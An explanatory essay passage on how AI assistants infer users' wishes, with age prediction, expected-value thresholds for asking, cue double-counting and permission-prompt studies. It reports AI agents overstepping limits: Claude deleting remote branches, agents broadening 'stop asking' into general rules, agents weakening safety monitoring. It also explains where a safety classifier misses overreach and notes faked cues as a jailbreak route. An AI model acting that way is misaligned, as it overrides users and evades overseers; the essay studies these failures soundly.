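The restrictions could seriously harm an adult whom the system mistakes for a minor. If ChatGPT took Mara for a teenager, it might tone down the violence in a book that depends on it. A 19-year-old student who asks about drugs might get a more guarded answer than she needs. The system may be especially likely to misjudge teachers, because they ask about schoolwork all day, and people who keep unusual hours. As with other inferences from apparent identity, mistakes may affect some groups more than others, which is why Ofcom wants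 services to test for differences in error rates.

OpenAI's system reduces the harm in two ways. It notifies an adult when it moves her to the teen version, so she doesn't have to guess why the answers have changed, and once she passes an age check, it won't treat her as a teen again. An adult who starts in the teen version because the system knows too little about her is worse off. She can look up her age category in the settings, but she may never think to, and her account may not offer verification.

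Biometric Update notes that an adult misjudged as a minor has to appeal with a selfie. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. That limits what a leak could expose, but the user still has to trust Persona, a company she didn't choose. If she doesn't want OpenAI to analyse her habits to estimate her age, the alternative on offer is the same check, so she apparently can't keep both her face and her habits private.

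These burdens fall partly on people who have never wanted adult content. Behavioural prediction profiles everyone to find the minors, while universal verification would avoid the profiling but require everyone to prove who they are. The UK is moving towards more verification. Services in Ofcom's sample of 32 completed over 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, and those that used outside providers paid a median of about six pence a check. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom has backed four age-check methods for a planned ban on social media for children under 16, and that many adults will have to verify their age too.

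There may be less intrusive ways to check age. Baker (2026), writing on the Open Rights Group's social network, points out that Ofcom's new list seems to leave out age signals from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. Someone who has already proved her age to one of them could let it confirm her age range to other services, without handing over more documents. An assistant could use such a signal too, and could wait to ask for it until the user requested something that depended on her age, so Mara wouldn't have to prove her age to get help with punctuation.

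## How much evidence is enough, and when to ask

Answering a question about her wishes is much less trouble for a user than proving her age, but it still takes some effort. For each of Mara's requests, the assistant can keep the default, relax it based on a guess, or ask her. The best choice depends on how likely she is to want the change, how much she gains if the guess is right, how much she loses if it is wrong, and how much the question would bother her.

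### Working out the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the change. *B* is the benefit to her if the assistant relaxes the default and she wanted it to, and *H* is the harm if she didn't. Both are measured against keeping the default, which counts as zero. Relaxing the default is then worth, on average,

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

This is above zero when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should relax the default whenever the user is more likely than not to want it relaxed. If a wrong guess does four times as much harm, the assistant has to be more than 80% sure. Doctors reason similarly when they demand more proof that a patient is competent to make a riskier choice.

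Now suppose the assistant can ask, at a cost *c* to the user's time and patience. If she answers honestly, it relaxes the default only when she wants it to, so she gets *B* with probability *p* and never suffers *H*. Asking is therefore worth about

*pB* − *c*

Asking is better than keeping the default when *p* is above *c*/*B*, and better than relaxing it when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*H*. The assistant should therefore ask when *p* is between those two values, keep the default when *p* is lower, and relax it when *p* is higher. The range in which asking is best widens as the possible harm grows. It disappears when asking is too much trouble for what is at stake, as when the question is whether the assistant may use an emoji.

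### The chapter and the love scene

The figures in this table are purely illustrative. One unit is what Mara gains when the assistant handles a request the way she wanted.

| Request | *p* | *B* | *H* | *c* | Keep the default | Relax | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt feedback | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Explicit love scene | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

For the chapter, being blunt without asking is slightly better than asking first. But 0.9 is a generous estimate when the main evidence is that Mara swears at gangsters. If the probability were 0.7, asking would be better, with a value of 0.5 compared with 0.4 for being blunt without asking. With these values of *H* and *c*, the assistant should go ahead without asking only if it is more than 80% sure.

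The assistant's confidence also has to match how often it is right. In tests, models guessed users' unstated preferences correctly about half the time. If an assistant is 90% confident in guesses that are right only half the time, relaxing the default is worth nothing on average, while asking is worth 0.3. A developer can check for this by recording a model's confidence in its guesses and comparing it with the share that were right.

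The 0.6 for the love scene comes from a starting estimate and two cues. Suppose that one in five novelists who ask for a love scene want it to be explicit, or odds of 1 to 4. Each cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among users who want the change than among those who don't. If a violent manuscript has a ratio of 2 and heavy swearing a ratio of 3, the odds become 1 × 2 × 3 to 4, or 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6.

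Mara is then more likely than not to want the explicit version, but the probability is still below the 0.8 threshold for going ahead without asking. Without the cues, *p* would be 0.2 and the value of asking would be exactly zero. The manuscript is therefore a good reason to ask, but not to go ahead.

All this assumes that the developer and the operator allow explicit scenes. If they don't, the assistant shouldn't ask Mara whether she wants them, because it would have to refuse even if she said yes. The question would leave her 0.2 worse off with no possible benefit.

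### Cues that repeat each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only correct if the cues are independent both among writers who want explicit love scenes and among those who don't. In each group, writers who include violence would have to swear no more than the rest. This is plainly false of noir, where violence and swearing come with the genre. If the violence added no evidence beyond the swearing, the odds would be 3 to 4 and *p* would be about 0.43. Asking would still be best, but it would be worth 0.23 instead of 0.4.

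The mistake gets much worse when an assistant counts the same habit repeatedly. Mara has cursed well over 12 times in eight weeks. Suppose the assistant treats each curse as a new cue with a ratio of 1.5. After 12 curses, its estimate that she wants an explicit scene has risen from 20% to 97%, which is high enough to write one without asking. But if all 12 curses reflect only the fact that Mara swears, their combined ratio is still about 1.5 and the probability is only 27%.

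Memory makes it easier to count the same evidence twice. A stored line such as "likes raw, unfiltered writing" may look like new evidence when it only summarizes the old chapters. The assistant can also prompt the behavior it then treats as a cue. If it swears back at Mara and she then swears more, she may only be matching its tone.

Language models don't normally do this arithmetic when they answer, but they can still overrate a large amount of similar evidence. It is safer to group cues by what would explain them and count each explanation once. By that count, Mara's eight weeks provide perhaps two or three pieces of evidence about the love scene.

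### Cues that anyone can copy

A cue can also lose its value as people learn how it affects the assistant's answers. Suppose 60% of nurses who ask about a drug's maximum dose use hospital vocabulary, and 6% of other people who ask do. The vocabulary has a likelihood ratio of 10, so an assistant might reasonably answer more frankly when someone uses it. But someone who wants to poison a relative can get a guarded answer, rephrase the question and try again. Once 60% of such people have learned to use hospital vocabulary, it no longer distinguishes them from the nurses, and an assistant couldn't detect the change from any single conversation.

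Anyone can send a given signal, so the assistant's policy has to suit everyone who sends it, including people who do so because they know how the assistant responds. Persona jailbreaks depend on the same weakness.

Cues deserve more weight if they are hard to fake. Pasting in a paragraph of crime fiction takes a minute, while getting a false date of birth past a company that checks documents takes much more effort. Faking eight weeks of drafts used to be hard too, but a language model can now write them in an afternoon.

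The risk that a user is pretending hardly matters for style preferences. She has no reason to fake a liking for swearing, since all she would get is an assistant that swears. The assistant can therefore take her manner at face value when choosing its words, but it should be warier of relying on that manner when deciding what she is allowed to receive.

### When a correct guess still does harm

In the cases so far, harm occurred only when the assistant guessed the user's wish wrongly. With the painkiller, harm is possible even if the guess is right. Mara may sincerely want no warnings and still end up in hospital because she didn't get one.

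Let *q* be the probability that she doesn't know about the danger and that the warning would have changed what she did, and let *S* be the harm in that case. Leaving out the warning is then worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *qS*

If the assistant is certain that she dislikes warnings, *p* is 1 and the middle term vanishes. If sparing her a tiresome sentence counts as 1, a stay in hospital counts as −1,000, and *q* is 1 in 100, the total is 1 − 10, or −9. More evidence about her wishes cannot improve that total, because *p* cannot go above 1.

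Evidence about what Mara knows could change the result. If she had discussed this drug and alcohol with the assistant last week and clearly understood the risk, *q* might fall to 1 in 10,000. That would bring the total to 0.9, and the assistant could leave the warning out.

Asking Mara whether she wants the warning is not much use here either. She could not answer sensibly without knowing what it was about, and telling her that would already warn her, so the assistant might as well include the one-sentence warning.

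Harm to other people belongs in the calculation in the same way, since it doesn't depend on what the user wants. An operator's refusal rules out relaxing the default, so it can't be weighed as part of the calculation.

### Requiring the user to say so

A developer can decide that some defaults change only when a user says so, instead of leaving the model to estimate *p*. OpenAI does this with the defaults it ranks above guidelines.

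Contract law has long had rules for displacing a default. When a business sells goods in the United States, the law normally adds a promise that they are fit for their ordinary use. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales, a seller can exclude this promise by naming it, and in a written contract the wording must be conspicuous. A phrase such as "as is" usually works too. Earlier deals between the buyer and seller can also exclude the promise if they show a shared understanding that it didn't apply.

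That last rule allows a kind of inferred preference, but only from a history of similar deals. If Mara had accepted blunt criticism of eleven chapters, that would be a good reason to be blunt about the twelfth, but her swearing at gangsters isn't similar enough to count.

Requiring users to ask explicitly for a relaxed default can make them think about what they are giving up, leave a record, and show them exactly how to get what they want. It can also protect them from changes based on a model's overconfident guesses. But users who would like the change lose out if they never learn that they can ask for it. An operator can make this less likely by mentioning the option where users will see it.

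The rule and the formula give different results when a model is very sure. If *p* is 0.99 and the possible harm is moderate, the formula favours going ahead, while a rule that requires the user to state her preference forbids it. The rule seems wasteful when the default protects only her comfort, but it is right when the default covers something she has to authorise, because her statement then gives permission as well as raising *p*.

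### What a question can settle

Asking users works better for learning what they want than for learning facts such as their age. But asking what a user wants can fail when she hasn't made up her mind. If she has never received harsh criticism, for example, she and the assistant would learn more from trying one harsh paragraph than from her answer to a question about it.

The wording of a question can decide the answer. "Shall I be honest with you?" invites a yes and implies that the earlier feedback wasn't honest. Asking a writer how explicit she wants the sex to be may embarrass her, so *c* could be much higher for the love scene than for the chapter. If it rose to 0.7, asking would be worth −0.1, and the assistant would do better to write a discreet scene without asking.

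OpenAI wants its model to avoid trivial clarifying questions by assuming that a user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person. If the model is still unsure about downsides or side effects, it should choose something acceptable across the plausible cases. For Mara's chapter, that might be a frank verdict in plain, civil words, which would suit her fairly well if she likes blunt criticism and wouldn't hurt her much if she doesn't.

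### Approving without reading

A question is also worthless if the user says yes without reading it. There is good evidence that this happens in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs programs on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

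Most commands are routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

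The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result while introducing a replacement for the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that the old prompts worked badly. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to these factors, because it compares testers doing the same kind of work.

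Many people turn the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

To allow for careless approval, let *r* be the probability that a user approves something she doesn't want. Asking is then worth

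*pB* − (1 − *p*)*rH* − *c*

If she reads every question, *r* is zero and this is the earlier formula. If she approves everything without reading, *r* is 1, and asking is worse than going ahead by exactly the value of the time she spends answering. The assistant does what it guessed she wanted either way, but asking also leaves a record that looks like permission.

People do read some questions. Claude may present a plan for approval before a large piece of work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also come earlier, describe the result, and appear less often. An assistant will probably learn more from one question about the whole task than from forty questions about its steps.

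### Alternatives to asking

The assistant can often make a mistake less harmful instead of less likely. For example, it could write one comment on Mara's chapter more bluntly than the rest and see how she reacts. This lowers *H*, which lowers the threshold.

Whether guessing is better than asking depends partly on how often the choice will come up. Suppose Mara will paste in ten chapters, and the earlier figures for blunt feedback apply to each. If the assistant asks once and remembers the answer, asking is worth 10 × 0.9 − 0.2, or 8.8. If it guesses every time and never learns her preference, the ten guesses are worth 8.0. But if Mara would complain after the first blunt review that upset her, a wrong guess would hurt her only once, and starting bluntly would be worth 9 − 0.1, or 8.9.

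Trying something and watching the reaction works well as long as the user notices and objects when it's wrong. She usually will if she dislikes the tone, but she can't react to a referral she never saw, so the assistant could go on leaving it out indefinitely. Some people also stop using a product instead of complaining about its tone, so the assistant should be careful not to take their silence for approval.

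The assistant can also say what it has assumed, for instance "I've been blunter than usual because you seem to prefer that. Tell me if I'm wrong." Mara can read this in a few seconds and doesn't have to answer. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI's October 2026 rules have the model disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. Under the same rules, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. But disclosing an assumption afterwards is enough only when the user can still undo its effect.

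If the product allowed it, the assistant could write the love scene up to the point where a film would cut away, then offer to continue. Mara would have a usable scene whether or not she accepted. She could ignore the offer more easily than a question, and if she did, the default would stay in place.

A setting spares her from answering the same question repeatedly, and it records a choice she actually made. But people can choose settings that are too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any code in a particular programming language, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. Auto mode, which replaces the permission prompts, ignores these broad rules but follows narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies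 up code.

A setting or remembered instruction does less harm if its scope is limited. "Be blunt about this draft" applies to one book and expires when the draft is finished. If the memory had stored "skip the lecture" with the question that provoked it, the assistant could judge much better whether it applied to painkillers. Without such limits, a remark can become broader each time a model summarises it, as happened when agents turned "stop asking" about a small chore into a general rule.

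### Mara's inbox

"Clean up my inbox" leaves nearly every decision open. OpenAI uses a similar request to show how an assistant can pursue the wrong goal. A user says "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. Anthropic describes a real case in which a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). Claude found the branches on a remote server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

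Suppose the assistant finds a batch of old mail and is 90% sure that Mara wants it gone. Removing it is worth 1 if she does, but permanently deleting a message she needs costs 50. By the formula, the assistant would have to be more than 98% sure to delete the batch without asking. Its options come out like this:

| What the assistant does | Value |
|---|---|
| Leaves the mail alone | 0 |
| Deletes it without asking | −4.1 |
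| Asks first, and Mara reads the question carefully | 0.7 |
| Asks first, and Mara misses mistakes as often as the testers did | −3.6 |
| Archives it, so that *B* falls to 0.9 and *H* to 1 | 0.7 |

The testers' rate comes from a different task, and nobody has measured how carefully people check lists of newsletters. Still, archiving works as well as asking a question that Mara reads carefully, and it doesn't depend on her reading anything. She is impatient and probably won't study a list of 300 senders. If the assistant wants her opinion, it should show her the eight it is unsure about.

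OpenAI's October 2025 rules require an agent to work within a scope shared with the user. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. It also includes a time after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. The agent may not go outside the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest, and any agent it delegates work to has the same limits.

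For Mara, the scope could be a plan of three or four lines. The assistant would archive newsletters and promotions she hasn't opened for six months, leave alone anything written by a person, and finish by this evening. It would list anything else that looked like clutter for her to review. People do seem to read proposals like this, and she could approve it with one reply.

Under OpenAI's separate rule on side effects, the model should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, make backups before taking steps that are hard to reverse, and keep a record of what it did. This was a root-level rule in October 2025, but Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 edition moved it to the user level. Mara could now write "delete every newsletter and don't show me a list first", and the assistant could comply. Her impatience would still not be enough, because hints don't override a user-level default.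 Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that Claude Opus saw no practical difference, given what users could already do.

It is less clear how specific the instruction has to be. In the inbox example from October 2025, the user asked the assistant to delete old promotional mail, and OpenAI still disapproved of a reply that went straight ahead. Although the request named the kind of mail and the period, the user hadn't said that the assistant could skip a check on borderline cases, and a promotional message can contain a ticket or a receipt.

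Anthropic's auto mode requires similar judgments about what a user's words cover. A second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before Claude carries them out. It treats anything Claude chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make a repair.

The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations. Otherwise, an agent could argue that "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", which is the inference the classifier needs to check. When Anthropic let the classifier read Claude's messages and the results of its commands, it did worse on a set of cases where Claude had gone too far. A version that saw only the actions was too strict and blocked things that people had plainly requested.

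The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Claude at Anthropic. It missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though that figure is rough because there were so few cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The user may have asked for a general clean-up without mentioning the destructive step, for example, or approved something similar once. Anthropic calls such requests and approvals "approval-shaped evidence", and had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

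Even so, the classifier did much better than the testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may work on different things, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, though it still advises Claude Code users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

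OpenAI's agents made the same kind of mistake when they took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in October.

A classifier like Anthropic's could catch the assistant trying to delete Mara's 4,000 old drafts, because she never mentioned drafts. It might also allow the deletion, because she asked for a clean-up and had already approved one batch. The assistant can avoid relying on the classifier by leaving the drafts alone and mentioning them in the list she will see this evening.
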